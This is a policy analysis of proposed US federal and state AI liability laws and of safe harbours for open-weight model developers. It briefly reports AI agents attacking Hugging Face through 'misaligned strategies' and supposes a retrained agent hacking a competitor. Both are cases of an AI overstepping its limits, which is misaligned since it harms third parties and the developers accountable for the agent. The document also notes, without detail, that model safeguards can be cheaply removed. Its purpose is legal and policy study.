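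Title I of the draft contains a separate rule for chatbots, which would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harms to users that a chatbot's design or operation contributes to. The Federal Trade Commission would write and enforce minimum standards. State attorneys general could also sue and recover damages for their states' residents. The rule would protect only users, so it would not cover people whom a user attacks.

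Title I might not cover a developer that publishes only weights, because the draft defines a chatbot as an interactive service or software application, and weights need other software before anyone can chat with them. Title I would more naturally apply to the company that built the app. An open-weight developer that also offers its own chat app would be covered for that app.

Blackburn says the draft would promote innovation and protect children, creators and communities. It would also repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. The draft is meant to create a single federal rulebook, but Barnes & Thornburg doubt it would, because it lets states adopt stronger protections and keeps many of their generally applicable laws. The liability rules are also in tension with the views of the White House, which warns Congress in its framework's passage on children against "open-ended liability"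 that could lead to excessive litigation.

### Who would pay for a modified model

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer can be liable if it intentionally misuses a product or makes a "substantial modification". According to Mondaq, this means a deliberate change to the product's purpose, function or design that the developer has not authorised. The Blackburn draft would treat deployers who substantially modify a product as developers, with the same liability.

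The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences give advance permission for almost any change to an open-weight model. A company that retrained a model released under either licence, or even removed its safeguards, could argue that the developer had authorised the change and that the modification rule did not apply. Plaintiffs would then have more reason to sue the original developer than the company. Existing product liability law tends towards the opposite result, because a substantial change to a product usually protects the original seller.

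A developer could respond to the modification rule with a licence that forbids removing safeguards. Criminals would ignore the licence, but their changes would be unauthorised. The rule would therefore give American companies another reason to avoid permissive licences.

Both proposals would also limit how far a licence can reduce liability. The AI LEAD Act would make terms unenforceable if they waive users' rights or unreasonably restrict the developer's liability, and the Blackburn draft has a similar rule. A court would have to decide whether the disclaimer in an Apache or MIT licence is unreasonable when the developer charged nothing for the model. If it is, an open-weight developer would lose its main protection against businesses that download its files.

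Barnes & Thornburg add that the Blackburn draft would impose joint and several liability when a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, so the injured person could collect the whole award from either of them. If a court blamed a bankrupt modifier for 90 percent of an injury and a large developer for 10 percent, the developer would pay the whole award and could try to recover the modifier's share, with little hope of success. An open-weight developer has no say over who modifies its models or whether they carry insurance.

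Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, unless the deployer itself has done something wrong. If an American hospital software company built its product on OpenAI's gpt-oss, OpenAI would probably stay in the case and the software company might be dismissed. If the company had used DeepSeek, an American court might lack jurisdiction over the developer, and the company would have to stay in the case. The rule would therefore make American models legally safer for American businesses to use. H.R. 10152, the bill to promote American open models, has the same aim but would not change who can sue.

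The Blackburn draft includes a section on registering foreign AI developers, presumably so that plaintiffs and courts can reach them. A Chinese company with American customers might register, but one that only posts free weights would have less to lose by refusing, and copies of its models would still be on American computers.

None of the draft's section headings mentions open weights. A definition could still exempt open-weight models, but the basic scheme is designed for a developer that supplies a product to a deployer it can identify. It doesn't suit Ollama users or anonymous uploaders on Hugging Face well.

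### Liability for what agents do

The breach of Hugging Face shifted the liability debate in Congress from chatbots to agents. OpenAI attributed the incident to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). No criminal had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Proposals written in response therefore focus on misaligned behavior by agents rather than deliberate misuse, which dominates the debate over open weights, though some would affect both risks.

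Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes it as a way for people harmed by emerging AI systems to seek damages from developers. "Third parties" here means the victims, whereas the third party in the White House clause is the wrongdoer.

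The CLAIM Act's effect on open-weight developers would depend on whether an agent built on their model counts as theirs. A model's weights become an agent only when someone connects them to tools and gives them a task. If a logistics company builds an agent on a downloaded model and the agent wipes a supplier's records, the supplier could blame the logistics company, the model's developer or both. The fault standard matters just as much. Proof that it tested the model properly could protect the developer under a negligence standard but not under strict liability.

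The SAFE AI Act addresses the same kind of harm within a much larger regulatory scheme. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. They group it with the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, two other bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

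"Unintended" could mean unintended by the user or by the developer. If it means unintended by the user, the rule would apply to agents that cause damage nobody asked for. It would not help the twenty families or the bank attacked with a tool built on DeepSeek, because the killer and the attacker intended what the model did for them. If it means unintended by the developer, the rule would cover almost any crime committed with an open-weight model, since hardly any developer intends its users' crimes. The first reading seems more natural, because the rule concerns what the model does and not what a person does with it.

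Even the first reading is harder to apply when someone has modified the model. Someone might retrain an open-weight agent to finish tasks by any means, and the agent might then break into a competitor's system, which the modifier did not intend but made more likely. Holding the original developer responsible would make it liable for the effects of training it never saw. Congress could end the original developer's liability when someone else substantially retrains the model, but victims would then have to seek compensation from the modifier, who may have no money.

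*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Maloy wanted developers to show that they had "done their homework" before their systems came into wide use. The November announcement promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but did not mention compensation for injured people. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, so the liability rule may change.

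The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced on 1 October, has a clearer fault standard. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations by either.

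This standard would put many open-weight developers in a difficult position. A company that tests its model for hacking ability, as careful developers do, would know what the model can do and would therefore need reasonable safeguards, which other people can often remove easily. Good refusal training might be enough if courts judged the safeguards as released. But if courts required safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them, no developer could publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking without risking liability. The developer might also argue that it made only the model and that somebody else made the agent.

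Hawley reasons that other manufacturers already pay for the harm their products cause. "At the end of the day, they're a product", he said of agents at a Senate hearing on 30 September, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He predicted that companies would give more attention to training if they knew they would be liable. That is plausible for a company like OpenAI, which can change an agent's behaviour at any time. For an open-weight developer, the threat of liability works only before release, and the developer might respond by publishing nothing.

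Contracts, by contrast, are shifting liability from AI providers to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms allocate losses between the provider and its customer, but they do not bind third parties, such as a hospital or a software repository that an AI agent attacks. Proposals to help third parties therefore matter even to a provider with very favourable contracts.

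President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, arguing that it could slow American development. The White House has preferred voluntary safety commitments that it calls "morally binding". Krishnan reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, objected at the September hearing that companies could simply stop being morally bound. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, acknowledged concerns about AI but emphasised its possible uses.

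According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), some senators discussed in September whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators called this a "duty of care", the phrase courts use in negligence cases, but giving the secretary this power would not by itself let an injured person sue.

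The November 2026 elections improved the prospects of the bills that would increase liability. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. All the pending bills will lapse in January, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, probably including Hawley. The bills would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, which Democrats do not have on their own.

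## Self-certification or outside verification as the condition of protection

If Congress offers open-weight developers a safe harbour, it will have to decide what they must do to qualify and whether anyone checks. The definition in H.R. 10152 depends on who made and released a model, so it would not settle either question. State legislatures have gone into more detail. In 2026 Illinois considered and shelved a bill that would have accepted a developer's own published documents. California spent about eighteen months deciding how much an outside audit should count in court.

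### Four ways to qualify

A statute could make liability protection conditional on the developer publishing safety documents, filing a signed declaration with an official, passing an outside audit, or obtaining government approval. The first two are self-certification, because nobody else has to agree before the protection begins.

| Condition | What someone checks | When | Who checks | Cost to a small laboratory | If the statement is false |
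|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing documents | Whether the documents exist and cover the required topics | Usually only after a lawsuit | A judge | Writing, plus whatever testing it chooses to do | The developer may lose its protection if the plaintiff finds out |
| Filing a declaration | The same, plus the truth of a signed statement | When an official looks into it, or after a lawsuit | An official or a judge | Slightly more | A fine or prosecution is also possible |
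| Outside audit | Records, procedures and sometimes the model | Before certification and at intervals afterwards | A private auditor | The auditor's fee and staff time | The developer can lose its certificate, and a complicit auditor its licence |
| Government approval | The model and the developer's evidence | Before release | An agency | Staff time, delay and possibly a fee | The agency can withdraw approval, and lying to a federal agency can be a crime |

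A declaration is hardly more burdensome for a developer than a published document, but it gives officials something to act on. Unless the statute separately penalises false reports, a developer that publishes a false safety report may face no consequences until someone is hurt, sues and discovers that the report was false.

Audit costs are hard to predict while the profession is so new. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire auditors, but only from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that this leaves about a year and a half to build auditing expertise.

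Under a government approval system, a developer would need official permission before publishing a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for something close to this in June 2026. According to an essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), he proposed mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold and government power to block or reverse releases that fail high safety standards. Nobody can reverse the release of weights that have already been downloaded, so the government would have to make the right decision before publication.

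### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model at release.

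A critical harm means at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill covers only frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

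These thresholds have odd results. The twenty families in the earlier example could still sue because twenty deaths fall below the threshold, but the developer would have a defence if the same pathogen killed 120 people. If a criminal directed a model to break into a hospital's network, the attack would involve human intervention, so the shield would not apply however many patients died.

A university that publishes smaller models could not qualify either, although publishing documents is the one condition it could easily meet. PPC Land (2026), citing Wired, reports that the thresholds would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

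The protocol would have to summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and security, and explain whether it used outside assessors. The bill sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model, so a developer could choose lenient thresholds, follow its protocol and still qualify for protection.

That leaves recklessness as the main limit, and alarming test results would be good evidence of it. But the developer could redact the public report to protect trade secrets, and victims might then need a lawsuit to see the full results. The bill does not specify who has to prove whether the developer was reckless, which could decide whether such a lawsuit lasts long enough for victims to see them.

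A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that a model would differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. Suppose a company offers a model through its own servers for six months and then publishes the weights. The company could argue that the model is the same one it already evaluated. A plaintiff would answer that publishing the weights changed the risk, since the company can no longer watch users or cut them off.

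The bill would also accept a developer with a similar protocol that agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements or to let a federal agency evaluate its models. A developer relying on a federal agreement would have to certify to the state attorney general that it had one. The protection would not depend on what the agency found. A materially false certification would violate the act, but the bill contains no penalty for it.

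OpenAI backed the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified that inconsistent state rules create friction without doing much for safety, and that state laws can help if they lead towards a common federal system. Her argument supports uniform rules but does not explain why those rules should protect developers from liability.

Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). That was an exaggeration, because the bill did not protect reckless developers or cover smaller disasters. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll may not reflect opinion on the bill, because it asked about exemption in general and the bill's exemption was conditional.

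Cunningham conceded in April that the final text was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief. The Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times and sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May without a floor vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Five days later the Illinois House gave final approval to SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that bill (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026).

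### Fathom's model and California's SB 813

Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a system in which companies volunteer for outside certification. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains that an independent verification organization (IVO) would certify that a company meets a heightened standard of care in a particular risk area, such as children's safety, and the company would get some legal protection in return. Fathom hopes that enough states will adopt the system to make it national without action by Congress.

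The first version of California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state attorney general designate private certifiers for AI models. A certificate in force at the time of an injury would be an affirmative defence to any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff described this as near total immunity in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In their example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

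McNerney agreed to replace the defence in California's SB 813 with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, which a competent expert witness could often supply. The Judiciary Committee had approved the bill by ten votes to none, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Later versions dropped the presumption too, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

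Governor Gavin Newsom signed the pared-down SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes the phrase as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

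The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company met good industry standards. If so, California has given audited developers very little new protection. An audit could even hurt a developer that reads the auditor's list of a model's weaknesses and then releases the model.

The law also defines a covered audit narrowly, as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a company with careful procedures could pass even if its model were dangerous. An amended version from June 2026 would have created advanced standards for judging whether a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose and foreseeable misuse. The final law contains no such standards, though it requires an IVO to show expertise in assessing risk.

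### Licensed auditors in the federal draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require audits of large frontier developers. Under section 112, each developer would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within a year of the act becoming law and every six months after that. Auditors could examine unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems.

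The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own published safety framework and whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The draft defines "good enough" as ensuring that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An accountant can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but weighing better medical research against a small chance of a man-made epidemic is closer to what a jury does in a negligence case.

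TechNet, an industry group, raised a similar objection to the Illinois audit duty, arguing that private firms would make highly subjective decisions without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. His answer addresses whether there are enough auditors, but not what level of risk they should accept.

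If an auditor learned between audits that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this to the Center, and the developer would have another seven to respond. A developer that broke the audit rules or materially misrepresented the findings would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. An auditor may not knowingly misrepresent its findings and could lose its licence.

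The draft shields auditors from liability but apparently not the developers they audit, and it preserves remedies under state common law. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious physical injury that resulted from wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. They could not see the auditor's files until a judge had decided any early motion to dismiss. Without such protection, few firms might take on the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But with it, a careless auditor would risk little beyond its reputation and its licence.

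Congress could turn the draft's audit scheme into a safe harbour by giving liability protection to developers that receive a favourable audit report. It would then need to let smaller developers volunteer for audits, because the draft requires them only for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The draft is stricter than SB 3444 about publishing the weights of an existing model. It lists this as an example of a "substantial modification" when the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a report on the model before or at release.

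### Whether developers should judge themselves

Self-certification is fast enough for open-weight development. People publish modified versions of popular models far faster than any auditor or agency could review them. Most are minor variants made by people with no budget for lawyers.

Self-certification is also cheap, and it gives no official or licensed firm a veto over publication. Supporters of outside checks can reply that a safe harbour leaves uncertified releases lawful. But hosts and insurers might later insist on certificates, and a small laboratory that could not afford one would struggle to get its models used.

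Lawmakers also have a reason to wait until people know what a good test looks like. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cautioned them against setting expectations too early about which rules should exist and who should certify compliance. In 2024 Anthropic, which favoured outside testing, admitted that the right standards were not yet obvious. A bad official test could be worse than none if it gave developers a reason to stop looking for other dangers.

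A developer that certifies itself chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and decides whether it has passed, often with a release date approaching. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind a companion law on auditors, as saying that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework". Open weights partly address this problem because anyone with enough hardware can download the model and repeat the published tests, which is much harder with a closed model. But outsiders can start only after release, when it is too late to withdraw the model.

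Since the 1960s, American carmakers have certified for themselves that each new car meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests a sample after the cars go on sale and can order recalls. Under the statute, meeting a standard does not exempt a company from common-law liability, though courts have sometimes found particular claims preempted. Carmakers can therefore sell cars based on their own certification, but it does not give them a general shield from lawsuits.

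Emissions rules are stricter on paper, since the Environmental Protection Agency must certify a car before it goes on sale, but the agency relies heavily on manufacturers' own test data. Volkswagen exploited this by selling about half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that detected a laboratory test and cut emissions only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

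Most carmakers did not do what Volkswagen did, so the case does not prove that self-reporting always fails. It suggests that government approval based on a company's own data is a weak independent check, and that unannounced outside tests are worth more than additional self-certification. The remedy is different for open-weight models. Volkswagen could buy back or repair its cars, but a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

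Outside certification can also become a formality. The staff of California's Senate Judiciary Committee warned that SB 813 could lead to a "check-the-box" approach, in which developers do what the certificate requires and then stop looking for other risks. They objected mainly to the immunity attached to the certificate, so their criticism would apply at least as strongly to a shield based on self-certification.

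Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they judge usually pay them. The committee's staff feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The original version of SB 813 would have had certifiers audit their own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, considered itself one of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier.

California's final rules address the more obvious forms of this conflict. An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The companion law, AB 1405, bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. It also bars anyone from working on an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the client in the previous twelve months.

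A developer can still choose the auditor it expects to be most lenient and replace one that is too strict. Congress could prevent that by having the Center assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Another possibility is compulsory insurance, which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested during the debate on SB 3444. An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a model's risk, though insurers may struggle to price that risk when thousands of outside users can alter the model.

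### What a certificate means for weights that others change

A certificate can reliably describe one exact set of files. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, lets anyone confirm that their copy is the certified one. If someone retrains the model, the hash changes and the developer's test results may no longer describe its behavior.

A rule modeled on the SAFETY Act that ended protection whenever a modified copy caused the harm would deny developers protection where they most want it. If protection instead covered every model derived from a certified one, a developer could test only the version it releases, with safeguards intact, and still be protected when someone makes that version dangerous with a couple of days' work.

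Under a better rule, certification would cover the developer's decision to publish the model. The developer would have to test the model as released, and again after seriously trying to remove its safeguards within a stated budget. Because removing safeguards can be cheap, even a small laboratory could probably afford a basic version, though expert evaluation of biological risk would cost more. If the results were acceptable, the developer would keep its protection when someone else made the kind of change it had tested for. Whoever made the change would need to qualify for protection separately.

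This would still not cover abilities that nobody could have discovered before release. Negligence law already excuses unforeseeable harm, so a certificate would mainly save the developer from having to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

SB 3444 was poorly suited to these problems. It required developers to describe how they would monitor a model only to the extent that they deployed the model themselves. A company that published weights and ran no service could have left out monitoring and still met the same condition as a company that monitored its users every day.

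### Designing the safe harbour

The choice of standard matters most. Congress could require more than a protocol and withhold protection when tests show that a model, after cheap modification, gives amateurs serious help towards mass killing that they could not get from existing models or public sources. This standard is harder to apply than a protocol requirement, and experts will disagree about borderline results, but it would tie protection to how dangerous the model is.

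Self-certification seems sufficient for small models that show no sign of dangerous abilities. For the most capable models, Congress could require an outside test before release. The dividing line should depend partly on capability, because a small model trained for biology might be more dangerous than a much larger general one. A developer would then need a short screening test to learn whether it could self-certify.

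The developer should keep the raw test results, the methods and a hash of the released files. Public reports can leave out details that would help an attacker, but a complete copy should go to an agency or another trusted holder before release, so that nobody can alter it after an accident. The federal draft would require large developers and auditors to keep audit records for five years, and California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep theirs for ten. The longer period suits open weights better, since people may use a model for years after its developer stops supporting it.

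The first version of SB 813 made protection depend on a certificate being valid on the day of the injury. That rule suits a company that can switch its model off, but an open-weight developer could lose protection because of a danger discovered after release, when it can no longer recall the model. Congress could instead base protection on whether the certificate was valid at release, on condition that the developer publishes a warning and stops distributing the files when it learns of a serious new danger. Existing copies would remain in circulation, but the developer would have a reason to disclose the danger.

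Penalties for false statements need to apply even when no injury results, otherwise a developer could lie and go unpunished as long as no one was harmed. The federal draft's penalty of $1 million a day would ruin a small laboratory, while a company with tens of billions in revenue could pay it for weeks without much difficulty. A fine linked to revenue would work better for both. The draft sensibly excuses statements in a developer's published report that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

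A developer that deliberately conceals or falsifies a test should lose all liability protection, even if the deception had nothing to do with the injury. For honest mistakes, Congress could follow the RISE Act, under which a late update ends immunity only if the failure to update causes harm. Without that distinction, plaintiffs' lawyers would search every report for trivial errors, and small developers that had tried to qualify would get little protection.

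The developer should also have to prove that it qualified for protection. It has the test records, while the victims of an attack with a downloaded model may have only the public report. The judge could decide this question first and limit disclosure to the tests and the decision to release, which would spare an honest developer most of the cost of a full lawsuit. If judges had to decide before any disclosure, the families in the pathogen case would lose without seeing the test results that could have disqualified the developer.

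## The case for and against protecting open-weight developers

Liability can influence how carefully open-weight developers test a model and whether they release it. Supporters of a safe harbour mostly worry that liability would deter useful releases, while opponents worry that protection would encourage careless ones.

### Control before and after release

A common argument for protection is that people should be liable only for what they can control, and a developer can't control a model once others have downloaded it. The claim about control is largely true, and even supporters of open models accept it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* acknowledges it, as does the July 2026 open letter signed by Nvidia and others.

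Open-weight developers cannot monitor users or recall a model, which is a good reason not to require them to do either. But that does not excuse a developer that skipped a test before publication, when it had complete control. The twenty families in the pathogen example are complaining about a decision one company made when it already had alarming results from its own tests.

Opponents of protection argue that publishing the weights is voluntary and irreversible, and that anyone who takes such a risk with other people's safety should be held responsible for the result. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they make the "separate business decision" to release the weights.

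The first two of those premises are hard to dispute, but the third is too broad, because irreversibility is also part of what makes open weights useful. After the government suspended Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, developers who had lost access relied on the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*. If a hospital builds software on downloaded weights, no company or government can switch them off. So irreversibility is a reason to take more care before release, but not to make the developer liable for every later misuse.

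A developer can also run the model on its own servers for a few months before taking the irreversible step of publishing the weights. It would learn how people use the model with its safeguards in place, though not what they would do without them.

### How liability affects testing

Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is the chance multiplied by the harm, or $1 million. A $400,000 test would reveal problems the developer could fix, and fixing them would halve the chance. The test prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying.

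A developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy the $400,000 test, because it would save $500,000 in expected damages. If Congress gave the developer immunity without requiring the test, it would have no legal reason to buy it, because there would be no damages to save. It might still test to protect its reputation, or because its staff care what happens.

Congress could instead grant immunity only to developers that run the test. A developer would then pay $400,000 to avoid $1 million of expected damages. But it would have no financial reason to run a second test that the statute did not require, even one that cost $10,000 and halved the remaining risk, so Congress would in effect decide which tests the developer ran.

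A developer may skip the test even without a shield. If victims could prove causation only half the time, perhaps because the attacker's records had disappeared, the test would save the developer $250,000. The test would pay for itself only if victims succeeded at least 80 percent of the time, which few lawyers would predict for a suit over a downloaded model.

Bankruptcy has an even larger effect, because a company with $50 million can't lose more than that, however much harm it causes. Halving a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss is worth $25,000 to the company, far less than the price of the test. Even if victims always won, a developer would need about $800 million in assets before the test was worth buying. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives a small developer little incentive to guard against disasters, and a shield would not reduce that incentive much. Liability works better for smaller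 harms that the company could pay for.

These calculations assume that everyone knows the probabilities, but nobody does. If the original chance were 1 in 2,000, the test would prevent only $250,000 of expected harm and would not be worth buying under any rule.

### Benefits that go to other people

When a developer publishes a model, most of the benefit may go to people who pay it nothing. The July letter gives startups, universities and public institutions as examples, since they can use advanced models without training their own. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey of founders in the network of Y Combinator, a startup investor, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. A developer that has to pay for all the harm but receives only a small part of the benefit may withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

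To include this problem in the earlier example, suppose the release would earn the developer $600,000, perhaps through paid hosting, and bring total benefits of $5 million to everyone, including the developer. The table compares the developer's most profitable choice under five rules. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all harm, even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it skipped the test, and only for harm the test would have prevented.

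| Rule | Developer's choice | Developer's expected profit | Expected net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Keep the model private | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence, with accurate courts | Test, then publish | $200,000 | $4.1 million |
| Negligence, but careless developers escape half the time | Publish without testing | $350,000 | $4 million |
| Immunity without conditions | Publish without testing | $600,000 | $4 million |
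| Immunity only after the test, otherwise negligence with accurate courts | Test, then publish | $200,000 | $4.1 million |

Strict liability gives the worst result here, because the public loses a valuable model. Negligence law, if courts apply it accurately, does as well as a conditional safe harbour, because it already excuses a careful developer. The concern that liability deters useful releases therefore applies to strict liability, or to courts that make mistakes. If juries wrongly blamed a careful developer for half of the disasters that its test could not have prevented, the developer would lose $50,000 by publishing and would keep the model private, an outcome that a clear safe harbour could prevent.

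The safe harbour would fail, however, if careless developers usually escaped liability anyway, because they would have little reason to qualify for it. A developer that expects to escape liability half the time makes $350,000 by skipping the test and $200,000 by qualifying for protection.

This argument depends on the release bringing $5 million in total benefits. If it brought only $700,000, publishing would do more harm than good even after the test, and strict liability would give the right result. The industry's case for protection needs an estimate of how much a particular release is worth to the public, and nobody has a reliable way to make one.

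### Whether fear of lawsuits keeps models closed

There is little direct evidence that liability deters developers from publishing weights. Uren notes that Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab, a newer American AI company, have all published models without federal liability protection. These releases show that some companies find the risk tolerable, but they don't show how many other models companies kept private on their lawyers' advice.

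The July letter is modest evidence that the industry had more urgent concerns than damages suits. Its list of signatories grew from 25 companies to more than 270 within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. The signatories asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions on open models, but not for protection from damages suits. If their lawyers had thought such suits were the main obstacle to publishing, the letter would have been a natural place to mention them.

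The signatories may have been concentrating on a more immediate threat. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an argument against any government move to ban or limit open-weight models on safety grounds. Many signatories, including companies that sell chips, rent out servers or build products on other people's models, also had a commercial interest in resisting a ban. Their claims about competition could still be true, but they aren't evidence about tort law.

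The letter also supports "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". A negligence suit fits that description fairly well because it requires an actual injury, whereas many regulations apply before anyone has been hurt.

Leading American developers keep their models closed because they fear distillation and because they earn money by selling access, and a tort shield would not change that. Chinese developers publish their models partly because their government supports it, so their releases are also weak evidence of the effect of American liability law.

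Several groups have nevertheless proposed protection. In comments to NTIA, the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) suggested a "certification and testing safe harbor" for open models. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, has recommended voluntary federal guidelines and liability shields that vary with a system's risk. These proposals address a plausible fear of liability, but they don't show how often that fear stops developers from releasing a model.

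Better evidence would include releases that companies abandoned after legal review, the prices insurers charge for covering open models, and comparisons of similar developers before and after a liability law took effect. The Commerce Department could collect some of this evidence if H.R. 10152 became law.

Universities and small nonprofit laboratories have the most plausible reason to fear lawsuits, because legal fees could ruin them even if they won. They are also less likely than Nvidia to organise an open letter. If they are the developers being deterred, a way to get weak claims dismissed quickly would help them more than immunity from strong claims.

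### Competition with Chinese models

The argument from competition has three premises: American companies will use Chinese open-weight models if they lack good American ones, this is bad for the United States, and a liability shield would produce better American models.

The first premise has strong support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committees' November 2026 report on Chinese models found that the top American open-weight model placed tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. Uren writes that the report also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a short piece of text) when customers buy access through an API.

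Companies can switch away from Chinese models, though. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Cursor plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint. Cursor has more choice than most companies because its new owner, SpaceX, develops its own models.

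On the second premise, the committees warn of long-term dependence on Chinese suppliers and of security flaws that ordinary tests may miss. Uren finds the evidence on specific security risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI system could have hidden flaws. He thinks the bigger risk is that American laboratories fail to compete with models that are good enough and far cheaper.

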